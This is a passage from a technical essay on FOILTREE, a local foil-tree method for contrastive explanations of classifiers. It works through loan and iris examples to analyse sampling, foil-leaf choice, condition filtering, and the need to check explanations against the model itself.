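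Reversing the question also changes the tree and the answer. For "Why A and not B?", the software trains a tree to recognise B, and for "Why B and not A?", it trains a tree to recognise A. The refused applicant who asks why the bank did not approve her loan gets an answer about debts above 5 and income below 30. Suppose another applicant, with debts of 4 and an income of 35, asks why the bank approved the loan rather than refusing it. The foil is now "refuse" and the tree needs only the test "debt above 8", so the answer is that this applicant's debt is at most 8, with no condition on income.

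Both answers are true of the same program. Van der Waa and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that the foil is the class the user expected or is interested in, and everything else is compared with it. That is reasonable for one person with one question, but awkward for an auditor who hopes to combine explanations from both sides into a single rule.

With only two classes, A and B, part of the asymmetry between "why A and not B?" and "why B and not A?" disappears. Swapping the labels "foil" and "not foil" leaves the Gini impurity unchanged, so the same points with the same weights would produce the same splits. But the model gives each case only one output, so the two questions must concern different cases, and the software samples and weights the points around a different centre for each. Even if the two trees came out the same, the answer to the first question would draw on the conditions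 for B and the answer to the second on the conditions for A.

*LIMEtree* (2020) instead trains a single tree to predict several classes at once. Answers about different foils for the same case can then come from one tree, which makes them easier to reconcile. The likely drawback is that a small tree must divide its few splits among all the classes, whereas a foil tree can use every split for the foil.

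### Sample size, kernel width and depth

FOILTREE samples points at random, so its explanations can be unstable, meaning that they differ between runs on the same case. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights, but later work does not support this. In *Tilia*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) got identical LIME explanations of an iris classifier when they fixed every random seed, and noticeably different ones when they varied the seeds. *Green LIME* (2025) also warns that repeated runs can produce conflicting results.

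Sampling more points makes the result less dependent on chance. Tree-building programs usually put a threshold halfway between two neighbouring sampled values. If the true debt limit is 5 and the nearest sampled debts on either side are 4 and 7, the tree will use 5.5, and an applicant who relies on it and reduces their debt to 5.4 will still be over the limit. If the nearest sampled debts are 4.9 and 5.1, the threshold will be correct. Each extra point requires another call to the black-box model, and a larger sample can't correct a poor choice of kernel; it only makes the poor results more consistent.

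The kernel width determines how many of the points really count. Statisticians estimate this by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the effective sample size. For the four points in the earlier calculation, it varies with k as follows:

| Kernel width k | Foil's share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000003 | 2.0 |
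| 1 | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 3.4 |

A narrow kernel keeps the tree focused on the case but leaves it with few effective points and almost no foil points. A wide kernel uses more of the sample but lets distant parts of the model's boundary influence the splits.

Visani and colleagues measured this trade-off for LIME's linear surrogate. On a toy model with one feature, widening the kernel steadily improved stability but worsened the fit to the model. They propose setting a required level of fit and then using the widest kernel that achieves it. With a required fit of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best width differed between two people in a medical data set, so a fixed default is unlikely to suit every case. LIME's implementation in the R programming language nevertheless sets the width to the square root of the number of features, according to SLDS-LMU. *Green LIME* describes the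 right choice as still under discussion.

The surrogate also has to fit the model well near the case being explained. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, most of the sampled points lay relatively far from the case, and the surrogate agreed with the model better there than nearby. Average agreement can therefore be high even when the surrogate makes errors near the case, where they matter most.

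Depth, the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf, has a similar effect. A tree of depth 1 can't express the rule for approving the loan, which needs one test on debt and another on income. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so with a sample of 500 points, many leaves might hold a single point, and the lower tests would reflect random variation in the sample. Li and colleagues, who replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a tree, tried depths from 2 to 10 and chose among them by testing each tree on held-out points.

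A split will survive a new sample only if its lead over the next-best split is larger than the change in impurity that the sample causes. If two features separate the foil almost equally well, a few different points can reverse their order. A change near the top of the tree is especially disruptive because later splits use only the points that earlier splits pass down.

In their experiments, replacing LIME's linear model with a tree improved the fit to the model being explained for all 21 classes they examined, but it made the explanations more stable in only 11 of 20 comparisons. They measured instability on a scale where 0 means repeated runs pick out the same features. For one class of iris, instability fell from 0.13 to 0, while on a data set of radar signals it rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Their trees predict probabilities and give each feature's importance, so these figures don't transfer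 directly to FOILTREE. FOILTREE's explanations also include exact thresholds, which can shift between runs even when the features stay the same.

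## Reading the explanation off the tree

The remaining steps need no further calls to the black-box model, and an invented loan application can illustrate all of them. The applicant has an income of 28 and debts of 12, both in thousands of dollars, and has been employed for 2 years. The bank's model refers her application to a loan officer, and she asks why it did not approve the loan. The fact is "refer" and the foil is "approve". This is a different bank from the one in the earlier examples, and the foil tree for this applicant has four tests and five leaves:

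| Leaf | Conditions from the top of the tree down | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | income ≤ 35, debt ≤ 5 | approve (8 samples, 60% pure) |
| B | income ≤ 35, debt > 5 | not approve |
| C | income > 35, debt ≤ 20, years employed ≤ 1 | not approve |
| D | income > 35, debt ≤ 20, years employed > 1 | approve (120 samples, 95% pure) |
| E | income > 35, debt > 20 | not approve |

Each percentage is the approved applicants' share of the leaf's total weight, so 60% of 8 samples need not be a whole number.

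### Finding the fact-leaf

The software finds the fact-leaf by running the applicant through the tree. Her income is below 35, so she goes to the test on debt. Her debts are above 5, so she ends up in leaf B. Its label, "not approve", matches the decision of the bank's model.

A foil tree can also misclassify the case. If this one had put the applicant in a leaf labelled "approve", the nearest foil-leaf would be the one she was already in, and the software would have no difference to report. Van der Waa and colleagues got some explanations with no conditions when they used a diabetes data set, but they don't say whether misclassification was the reason.

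### Choosing the foil-leaf

Leaves A and D both have the label "approve", so either could be the foil-leaf. Van der Waa and colleagues choose the leaf with the fewest decision nodes between it and the fact-leaf, B. Only one node, the test for debts of at most 5, lies between B and A. The path from B to D has four nodes, going up through that test to the test on income, then down through the tests on debt and years employed. Under this nearest-leaf strategy, A is the foil-leaf, and the explanation is that the applicant's debts would have to be at most 5.

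This is a poor choice because leaf A rests on only 8 samples, and 40% of their weight belongs to applicants the model did not approve. She could pay off $7,000 of debt and still have a considerable chance of being refused the loan. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest leaf may cover few points or have a high error rate.

A small, mixed leaf also makes the explanation fragile. If a new sample lowered the approved share in A from 60% to 45%, the label would change to "not approve" and D would become the nearest foil-leaf. The same applicant would then get an explanation about her income instead of her debts.

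Robeer's package offers four strategies for choosing the foil-leaf:

| Strategy | What it favours | Choice in the loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| closest | the shortest explanation | A |
| size | the leaf with the most foil samples | D |
| impurity | the most informative foil-leaf | D |
| random | nothing in particular | A or D |

If "most informative" means the lowest Gini impurity, D is the most informative, with an impurity of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, compared with 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for A.

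Size and purity favour the same leaf here, but they can conflict. Choosing by purity alone favours tiny leaves, which can be pure by luck. If a model approves 70% of the applicants in some region, a leaf with three samples from that region will contain only approved applicants about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and it would then rank above D. Choosing by size alone can select a large but very mixed leaf. A leaf with 700 samples would rank above D even if only 400 of them (57%) were approved.

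The nearest leaf doesn't necessarily require the smallest change, because distance is measured in nodes. Leaf A would be one node away whether its test was for debts of at most 11, which the applicant could reach by paying off $1,000, or for debts of at most 1.

The nearest leaf does not always give a shorter explanation, either. Of the four nodes between B and D, one is the debt test on the way up, which adds no condition to the explanation, and two are tests that the applicant already passes. Only the condition on income is left, so D's explanation can be as short as A's.

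For someone who wants a loan, D is the better choice because the evidence for it is much stronger and the explanation need not be longer. But the tree has two routes to approval, and an explanation based on one leaf leaves out the other. An applicant who could easily pay off her debts but has no prospect of a raise would also want to know about A, and to be warned that it is less certain.

### Weighting the path

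Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a more general way to choose the foil-leaf. They treat the tree as a graph, give each edge between two nodes a weight, and look for the path with the lowest total weight from the fact-leaf to a foil-leaf. If every edge has a weight of 1, this is the nearest-leaf strategy. The path from B to A then has a total weight of 2, and the path from B to D has a total weight of 5.

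"Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees" suggests basing the weights on accuracy, so that more accurate nodes and leaves have lower weights. The search could then choose a more accurate leaf even if it is farther away. The paper predicts that the resulting explanations would be longer and more complex but would hold more generally.

They give no formula, but a simple one shows the trade-off. Suppose each edge costs 1 and the software adds a penalty of c times the foil-leaf's error, which is 0.40 for A and 0.05 for D:

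| Penalty c | Cost of A | Cost of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.00 | A |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.25 | A |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.50 | D |

The choice switches from A to D when c is about 8.6. Someone has to decide how many extra steps a gain in accuracy is worth, and that decision can change the whole explanation. The search is easy because only one path connects any two leaves of a tree, so the software can add up the penalty for reaching each foil-leaf and choose the leaf with the lowest total.

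Weights can also represent how hard a feature is to change. *CEnt* (El Zini, Mansour and Awad, 2023), a later method, trains a local tree and runs a shortest-path search on it. All edges have the same weight by default, but a user can set a weight for each feature, for example by giving a change of job twice the weight of moving house. Some features can change in only one direction. A person who has a degree can't lose it, so an edge that requires having no degree gets an infinite weight, and the search never uses it.

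El Zini and colleagues remove features that can't change at all, such as gender, from the input before training the tree. This guarantees that no explanation will involve a change of gender, but the tree also can't show whether the model uses gender. Removing these features is reasonable when the explanation is meant as advice, but it is a serious loss for someone who suspects discrimination.

Weighting features by difficulty can work badly if the search counts every edge on the path. Suppose the applicant thinks raising her income is three times as hard as changing anything else. The path from B to D uses both edges below the income test, so its total weight rises from 5 to 9. That total also counts the tests on debt and years employed, which she already passes. Counting only the conditions she fails would make more sense. Leaf A would then total 1 and leaf D would total 3. If all features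 were equally hard to change, both leaves would total 1, and the software could use purity to choose between them.

### Removing shared conditions

After choosing a foil-leaf, the software compares the conditions on the two paths. Van der Waa and colleagues describe this step in two ways that give different results. In their list of steps, they remove every decision node above both leaves, including the lowest common ancestor, which is the last node the two paths share. In their conclusion, they keep the tests from that node downwards.

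Removing every shared node would ruin the explanation. The tests on income and debt lie above both A and B, so removing them would leave no condition to separate these two leaves. For D, this rule would remove the test on income and leave "debt at most 20" and "more than 1 year employed", the two conditions the applicant already meets.

Keeping the lowest common ancestor gives "debt at most 5" for A. For D, it gives all three conditions: income above 35, debt at most 20 and more than 1 year employed. Van der Waa and colleagues almost certainly intended this rule. In nine of their twelve tests, the method found at least one difference for every case. Under the other rule, it would have found none for any case whose nearest foil-leaf was right next to the fact-leaf.

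A shared condition still applies after the software removes it from the explanation. "Debt at most 5" comes from a leaf for people with incomes of at most 35. Suppose the applicant pays her debts down to 4 and takes a new job with a salary of 40. If the bank counts only years with the current employer, she now has 0 years and falls into leaf C, "not approve". She made the change that the explanation named, but her new income moved her to a part of the tree where that change isn't enough.

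### Conditions the applicant already meets

Of D's three conditions, only "income above 35" helps explain why the applicant was not approved. She already meets the other two, since her debts of 12 are below 20 and her 2 years of employment are more than 1.

Comparing the two leaves does not show this, because leaf B has no upper limit on debt. It also contains people with debts of 25, for whom "debt at most 20" is a real difference. The software must therefore check each condition against the applicant's own data. Van der Waa and colleagues keep conditions "that hold for the foil-leaf but not for the fact-leaf", which leaves it unclear whether their method makes this check.

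LORE, another method that reads explanations off a local tree, has a function for this check. According to its documentation, KDD Lab's *lore sa.surrogate.DecisionTreeSurrogate*, the function compares a case with a counterfactual rule and returns only the conditions that the case fails.

Robeer's package doesn't seem to filter out conditions that the case already meets. In one run on the iris data, it gave three reasons why a model had predicted Setosa instead of Versicolor: a petal length of at most 2.528 cm, a petal width of at most 1.704 cm and a sepal length of at most 5.159 cm. But 49 of the 50 Versicolor flowers in the data also have petals no wider than 1.704 cm. That condition separates Versicolor from the third species, Virginica, which usually has wider petals. It very probably comes from the path to the Versicolor leaf, and the flower already met it.

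This can mislead readers who follow the package's documentation and reverse every condition. In its own example, the reasons for Setosa instead of Versicolor are a sepal length of at most 6.517 cm and a petal width of at most 0.868 cm. Robeer explains that if the flower had exceeded both limits and was otherwise unchanged, the model would have predicted Versicolor. The claim about sepal length looks doubtful, since 42 of the 50 Versicolor flowers are below that limit too.

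In the loan example, reversing the conditions would give bad advice. Stated in the same way, the explanation from leaf D would be that the model did not approve the loan because income is at most 35, debt is at most 20 and the applicant has been employed for more than 1 year. Reversing all three gives an income above 35, debt above 20 and at most 1 year of employment. An applicant who followed this advice would take on more than $8,000 of extra debt and end up in leaf E, which is also "not approve".

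The conditions she already meets are still worth mentioning because she has to keep meeting them. If she reads only "income above 35" and changes employers for a higher salary, she may end up in leaf C again. It would be better to report the two kinds of condition separately: her income would have to be above 35, while her debts stay at or below 20 and her time in employment stays above 1 year.

### Merging conditions on the same feature

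A path can test the same feature more than once. Suppose the training program had split leaf D again, at debts of 15. The path to the new leaf with the lower debts would then include both "debt at most 20" and "debt at most 15". Everyone who meets the second condition also meets the first, so the software can drop the first. If a path has two lower limits, the software keeps the higher one. An upper and a lower limit together form a range, such as debts above 8 and at most 15.

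Van der Waa and colleagues remove shared conditions before merging the rest, which can lose one end of a range. Suppose the tree had split leaf B at an income of 32 and labelled the upper half "approve". That leaf would cover incomes above 32 and up to 35. The upper limit comes from the test at the top of the tree, which both leaves share, so the software removes it and reports only "income above 32". A man with debts of 25 who raised his income from 28 to 40 would satisfy that condition but land in leaf E instead. Merging first would have kept the full range. "Income between 32 and 35" is an odd condition to give a loan applicant, but it accurately describes the leaf and might prompt someone to check the tree.

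Some splits should not appear in an explanation. If both halves of D have the label "approve", the extra test at 15 does not change the label, but an explanation based on the lower half would still give 15 as the limit on debt. An applicant with debts of 18 might then pay off $3,000 unnecessarily. KDD Lab's package has functions that prune duplicate leaves and compact repeated conditions, and a foil tree would benefit from both.

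### Putting the difference into words

The software can describe the difference from the fact's side, by stating what is true of the applicant, or from the foil's side, by stating what would have to be true for approval:

| Wording | Using leaf A | Using leaf D |
|---|---|---|
| Fact's side | "not approved because debt is above 5" | "not approved because income is at most 35" |
| Foil's side | "for approval, debt should be at most 5" | "for approval, income should be above 35" |

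Robeer's package uses the fact's side, and the sample dialogue by van der Waa and colleagues uses the foil's side. The fact's side is the more direct answer to a "why" question, and the applicant can check it against her own records. The foil's side is more useful to someone who wants to change the outcome.

The table has "not approved" instead of "referred" because the tree doesn't separate referrals from refusals.

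Switching an explanation between the fact's side and the foil's side means reversing each condition, which is safe only for conditions that the applicant fails. She meets the employment condition, so it can't be worded sensibly from the fact's side. "Not approved because she has been employed for more than 1 year" would suggest that steady employment counted against her.

Reversing conditions is also tricky when the applicant fails more than one. Take the man in leaf B, who has an income of 28, debts of 25 and 2 years of employment. From the foil's side, the explanation using leaf D is that he needs an income above 35 and debts of at most 20. From the fact's side, it becomes "not approved because income is at most 35 and debt is above 20". Either problem alone keeps him out of leaf D, but he might well conclude from this wording that the bank objects only to the combination, and that fixing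 one problem would be enough. The negation of "P and Q" is "not P or not Q", so a template that swaps the signs but keeps the "and" is misleading. It would be clearer to say that either problem is enough to keep him out.

Van der Waa and colleagues' example appears to confuse the fact with the foil. A user asks why a flower is Setosa and not Versicolor, and the system answers that to be Versicolor, the flower should have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. But no Versicolor flower in the iris data has petals narrower than 1.0 cm, and no Setosa flower has petals wider than 0.6 cm. The conditions describe Setosa, so the answer probably gives the fact's conditions as the foil's. Robeer's documentation correctly gives narrow petals as a reason for Setosa. A loan applicant who received a similarly reversed explanation might not notice the mistake.

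In the same dialogue, the system gives its answer in two stages. It first says only that one measurement should be smaller and the other larger, and gives the thresholds when the user asks how much. This keeps the first answer short and avoids numbers such as 2.528, which look more exact than a threshold from a random sample can be. But "smaller" and "larger" are wrong for conditions the case already meets. Without filtering, the explanation from leaf D would be that the applicant's income should be higher, her debts lower and her employment longer, and only the part about income would be true.

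The software can also turn the conditions into a concrete example. El Zini and colleagues leave features that are not on the path unchanged and move the others past their thresholds by a small random margin. For the loan applicant, a sensible example would have an income of 36, debts of 12 and 2 years of employment. Here too, the software should first set aside the conditions she already meets, or it might needlessly move her debts from 12 to nearly 20. An example is easier to picture than a list of limits, and the bank can run it through its model to check whether the result is "approve".

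## Checking the explanation against the model

A foil tree only approximates the model, so an explanation can describe the tree correctly and still be wrong about the model. Suppose the bank in the last example uses this formula, with money in thousands of dollars:

score = income + 2 × years employed − debt.

The model approves a loan at a score of 28 or more, refers scores from 18 up to 28 to a loan officer, and refuses the rest. The applicant has an income of 28, debts of 12 and 2 years of employment. Her score is 28 + 4 − 12 = 20, so the model refers her.

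The foil tree gave two possible explanations. According to leaf A, her debts would have to be at most 5, and according to leaf D, her income would have to be above 35. Running altered applications through the model tests both:

| Change to her application | Score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls to 5 | 27 | refer |
| Debt falls to 4 | 28 | approve |
| Income rises to 36 | 28 | approve |
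| Income rises to 36, debt rises to 20 | 20 | refer |
| Years employed rise to 6 | 28 | approve |

The explanation from leaf A fails because she could pay off $7,000 and still not get the loan. It has some use, since debt does count against her and the limit is only $1,000 too high, but she would have no way of knowing that. The explanation from leaf D passes at her current debts. But leaf D also allows debts of up to 20, and with an income of 36 the model approves her only if they stay at or below 12. The last row is a route to approval that the tree missed.

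These errors arise because the model trades income against debt, dollar for dollar, while each leaf has fixed limits.

### Making the check routine

The software should run this check before anyone sees the explanation. It copies the case, moves the features that fail a condition just past their thresholds, and runs the model on the altered copy. If the output is the foil, the explanation passes. If not, the software can move the features further, try another foil-leaf, or report that it has no valid explanation. El Zini and colleagues built such a check into their method, which tries up to 50 altered cases. If none of them changes the output, the method reports a failure and returns the last case it tried. A program that uses the method must check for the failure notice, or it will present that last case as an explanation.

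The check adds little computation, because the software has already called the model for every point in its sample. But passing one test confirms only one altered case, while a condition covers a range of values. The software should therefore also test cases near the limits of the foil-leaf, as in the fourth row of the table, which reveals the limit of 20 on debt.

No finite number of tests can settle the whole range without some knowledge of the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They consider all the models that a user thinks possible and that give the known output for the case, and define an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases. If the model can be any differentiable function, however steep, a counterfactual explanation is not informative. For example,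 such a model might approve the applicant with debts of 4 but refuse her with debts of 3.9.

A limit on how fast the score can change makes the same explanation informative. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that debts of 2 would give her a score of 30, and that the score never changes by more than one point per $1,000 of debt. She can then work out that the model would approve her with any debts up to 4.

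Günther and colleagues discuss anchors rather than foil trees. An anchor is a rule, much like the description of a leaf, that gives a set of conditions and the share of cases meeting them that get the same output. Anchors are informative if the model must be a shallow decision tree, but not if the tree can have any depth. They conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. The loan model is so simple that the bank could skip the foil tree and tell the applicant that she has 20 points and needs 28.

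This result concerns what a user can be certain of. Many real models are probably smooth enough for an explanation to hold for nearby inputs, but the user needs to be told so. Günther and colleagues suggest adding this information to explanations. They also accept that the problem matters less for debugging or exploring data than in legal or safety-critical settings.

### Errors near the case

The check is still needed when the surrogate and the model agree well on average, because they can agree much less near the case being explained. For 50 cases on the boundary between two classes, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found that the squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's probabilities averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case, where only 4% of the test points lay.

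The paper also compares the surrogate with a constant prediction, the model's average output on the sample:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error / constant prediction's error).

Skill is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than the constant. The surrogates' average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 near the case. The test was hard because the surrogates were nearly straight-line models and the boundary was curved. But errors at the boundary between fact and foil are the ones that matter, because a contrastive explanation is about that boundary.

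*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) also warns that a surrogate can be faithful on average but wrong in the region its explanation describes. It proposes anchoring, which forces the surrogate to match the model at the case itself. With anchoring, a small average error reliably indicated in practice that the explanation held in the region it described. Neither LIME nor FOILTREE uses anchoring, though a foil tree's software could at least confirm that the fact-leaf has the right label.

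Better surrogates also help. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a nonlinear one and changed how the points are sampled. The new method had smaller errors than LIME on every data set and classifier tested, so part of the criticism applies to linear surrogates and not to local surrogates in general. White and d'Avila Garcez, in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, argue that a satisfactory explanation must include a measure of its fidelity. For a foil tree, that measure would be most useful if it covered the area around the case and the chosen foil-leaf.

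Errors can also come from training the surrogate on impossible cases. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, random sampling from normal distributions around census records produced impossible values in 73% of the generated points. Most were negative capital gains or losses. For a person with neither, each value has a 50% chance of coming out negative, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Resampling real records from the neighbourhood produced no impossible values, and with a different set of features LIME's own sampler produced only 0.2%. The severity of the problem therefore depends heavily on the data, but a program can easily count the impossible points before training the tree.

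### Empty explanations

Sometimes the software finds no difference between the fact-leaf and the foil-leaf. On the diabetes data, van der Waa and colleagues got an average of 0.98 conditions per explanation for three of their four models. An explanation can't have a fraction of a condition, so at least about 2% of the explanations for these models must have been empty.

If the software lists only the conditions that the case fails, an empty explanation means that the tree has put the case in the foil-leaf, contradicting the model. It doesn't mean that nothing separates the fact from the foil. Such contradictions may well have happened on the diabetes data, where the trees' agreement with those three models was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

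The software can detect this by comparing the tree's label for the case with the model's output. If they differ, it should train a new tree with more points near the case or a larger weight on the case. If the tree has no foil-leaf, the sample probably contained too few foil points. El Zini and colleagues avoid this shortage by drawing 1,000 neighbours, half from the fact's class and half from the foil's. If nothing works, it is better to report "no reliable explanation found" than to return an explanation that gives no reason.

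### Reversed and overstated wording

A simple check could have caught the error in van der Waa and colleagues' sample dialogue, which presents Setosa's measurements as the requirements for Versicolor. Its two conditions are a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm:

| Species | Petal width (cm) | Sepal width (cm) | Flowers meeting both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 0.1–0.6 | 2.3–4.4 | 31 of 50 |
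| Versicolor | 1.0–1.8 | 2.0–3.4 | 0 of 50 |
| Virginica | 1.4–2.5 | 2.2–3.8 | 0 of 50 |

Software can check for this kind of mistake without calling the model. An explanation that lists the conditions for the foil is wrong if the case already meets them all, and 31 of the 50 Setosa flowers already meet both conditions.

According to the documentation of Robeer's package, the model "would have changed the outcome" from Setosa to Versicolor if the flower had exceeded both thresholds in the explanation. One threshold is given as a sepal width of 6.517 cm, but the widest sepal in the data is 4.4 cm. "Width" is evidently a slip, because the rule itself refers to sepal length.

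Even with the error corrected, the tree can't show that a wider petal would make the model label the flower Versicolor. Only the petal width would change. Setosa petals are at most 1.9 cm long and Versicolor petals at least 3.0 cm, so the altered flower would have a Setosa's petal length and a Versicolor's petal width. The training data contains no such flower, and the model might still label it Setosa. The explanation also sets no upper limit on petal width, so "more than 0.868 cm" includes 2.5 cm, a width found only in Virginica.

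The explanation should present the threshold as a property of the tree until tests on the model confirm it. Instead of claiming that a different measurement "would have changed the outcome", the software could test some altered flowers and report how many the model labelled Versicolor, which is less impressive but true.

### Different answers on different runs

Random sampling can also make explanations differ between runs, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists among LIME's limitations. *ABLE* (2025) requires an explanation to stay much the same when the random seed changes or the case changes very slightly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) adds that similar cases should get similar explanations. FOILTREE can give two nearly identical applicants different explanations by chance alone, because it draws a separate sample for each.

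A fidelity score may not reveal the problem. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* explained a model's outputs for 250 census records, then redrew each sample from the same pool of similar people. The most important feature changed in 8% of cases, while the average error stayed at 0.0064. Shuffling the columns of the sample, which breaks up the relationships between features, changed the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases and again hardly affected the error. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature differed in 90% of cases and the error rose to 0.0172, so fidelity detects some of these differences but not all.

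Running the software with many random seeds and counting how often each explanation appears is a better test of stability than fixing the seed, which gives the same answer every time but only hides the instability. Van der Waa and colleagues repeated their measurements three times to allow for randomness in building the trees. Three runs are reasonable for averaging scores but too few for judging one explanation. If a different explanation appears in 20% of runs, three runs will miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and 20 runs will miss it only about 1% of the time.

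Two different explanations can both be right. The loan model would approve the applicant if her debts fell to 4 or if her income rose to 36, so two runs can give these different answers without contradicting each other. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* makes a similar point about surrogates that weight the features differently but fit the model equally well. The software can run every explanation through the model, discard those that fail, and offer the rest as alternatives. Instability does more harm when the applicant sees only one answer, especially if the bank can rerun the software until it gets one it likes.

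### Redundant conditions

Decision trees are considered easy to interpret, partly because a path through a small tree is short. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can still be much longer than necessary. A condition is redundant if the other conditions on the path already guarantee the tree's output.

Suppose a bank flags a payment if it shows any of five warning signs. A decision tree has to test for them one after another, so a payment with only the last sign reaches its leaf through five conditions, with the first four signs absent and the fifth present. The fifth condition alone is enough to explain the flag. With 50 warning signs, the path would have 50 conditions and the explanation would still need only one. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens whatever order the tree tests the signs in, so a better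 training program can't prevent it.

Redundant conditions are also common in practice. Researchers trained trees on dozens of public data sets with two programs, and on average 32% of the paths from one program and 47% from the other contained a redundant condition. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small, 55% to 75% of the paths contained one.

The loan tree has the same fault in two of its five leaves. Leaf E covers people with incomes above 35 and debts above 20, but the tree never approves anyone with debts above 20, so the income condition is redundant. Leaf C covers people with incomes above 35, debts of at most 20 and at most 1 year of employment. Its debt condition is redundant because higher debts would only move the applicant to leaf E.

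*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a simple test for redundant conditions in an explanation. The software removes one condition and checks whether the rest still conflict with every path to a different label. If they do, the condition can be left out. Izza and colleagues' programs took less than a third of a second per tree, on average, to remove the redundancy.

Contrastive explanations are less prone to this redundancy. Izza and colleagues prove that an explanation of why the tree gave one output can be far shorter than the path to that output, but that a contrastive explanation always corresponds to what one path to another output requires. It is redundant only if a different path requires changes to just some of the same features. *Contrastive Reasons*, from the documentation of the Python toolkit PyXAI, describes how to compute contrastive explanations without unnecessary parts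 for decision trees.

But the shortest explanation of the tree isn't always the best explanation of the model, and neither is the one from the purest leaf. The man with an income of 28, debts of 25 and 2 years of employment can reach leaf A just by reducing his debts. To reach leaf D he also has to raise his income, so the explanation from D is redundant under Izza and colleagues' rule. Leaf D is much purer than leaf A, at 95% compared with 60%, but if he just meets its conditions, with an income of 36 and debts of 20, his score is only 20. Just meeting the condition for leaf A, with debts of 5, gives him a score of 27, one point short of approval. A leaf's purity describes its sampled points as a group, so it is a poor guide to the score this man would get.

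A condition can also be necessary in the tree but irrelevant to the model, if the tree split on a chance pattern in the sample. To find such conditions, the software can undo one change at a time in an altered case that has passed the check. If the model still returns the foil without that change, the explanation doesn't need the condition.

### Reading the rule as a cause or as advice

An explanation that passes all these checks still describes the model, not what makes people repay their loans. The model may score applicants with long employment higher only because employment length is correlated with something else in the data, such as age. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* notes that a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a model's errors and spurious relationships, so high fidelity is not evidence that the model is right. Reproducing these errors is useful to an auditor, because a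 surrogate that corrected them would hide them.

The applicant is more likely to read the explanation as advice. In an experiment with 121 people, Robeer found that contrastive explanations made participants more willing to act on a decision than non-contrastive ones did. A wrong explanation is therefore more harmful.

Even a correct explanation can be bad advice, because changing one feature in the world often changes others. The check on leaf D held her years of employment fixed, but they may restart at 0 if she changes employers to get the raise. Her score would then be 36 + 0 − 12 = 24, and the model would refer her again. She would need an income of 40 to avoid that.

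Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list requirements that would exclude some bad advice. The altered case should resemble real ones, and the person should be able to make the changes. They don't require a causal model, because they think building one is often infeasible, and they suggest that these two requirements can substitute for it. The substitute is only partial. An income of 36 with 2 years of employment is realistic, and the applicant can get a raise, but she couldn't tell from either fact that changing jobs would lose her four points. A bank that knows how its features are connected can include such effects in the altered application before running it through the model.

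Sokol and colleagues also want explanations to remain valid after realistic changes to the model. The applicant may need a year or more to raise her income by $8,000. If the bank retrains its model in the meantime, a score that would have earned approval when she asked may no longer be enough.

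## Other methods that answer the same question

FOILTREE works on almost any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Several other methods answer "why this and not that?", but most of those with stronger guarantees need more access to the model.

### Pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), published the same year as FOILTREE, proposes explaining an output partly by what is absent from the case. Doctors already reason this way. A cough, a cold and a fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and phlegm points to flu. Chills and phlegm are then pertinent negatives, features whose absence the diagnosis depends on.

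To find them, the software searches for a small addition to the case that changes the model's output. The search minimises a sum of penalties, the most important of which is

max(score of the fact − highest score of any other class, −κ),

where κ sets how clearly the other class has to win. If κ is 0, this penalty disappears once another class catches up with the fact. Further penalties keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. An optional one keeps the altered case realistic, using a network trained to reproduce typical cases. For an image of a handwritten 3, the search found a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

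When Dhurandhar and colleagues ran the altered cases through their models, every pertinent negative changed the output, on all three data sets they tried. Foil tree explanations need the same check before anyone can be sure that they hold for the model. The method of Dhurandhar and colleagues needs nine searches of 1,000 steps each, and the steps use the model's scores and their gradients, which measure how the scores respond to small changes in the input. It therefore wouldn't work if a bank released only "approve" or "refuse", although Dhurandhar and colleagues call the model a black box.

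The user can't choose the foil either. One data set came from a company that rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. For a medium-risk invoice, the search found that the rating would rise to high if the vendor were on a list of forbidden parties. That was the smallest change, but it doesn't help a vendor who expected a low rating. Replacing "any other class" in the penalty with a chosen foil would probably solve this. The search can also only add, which is more awkward for loans. If zero stands for no debt, it will never find that an applicant's debts should be lower.

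*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) later argued that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, so the faster methods for finding counterfactuals also find pertinent negatives.

### LORE

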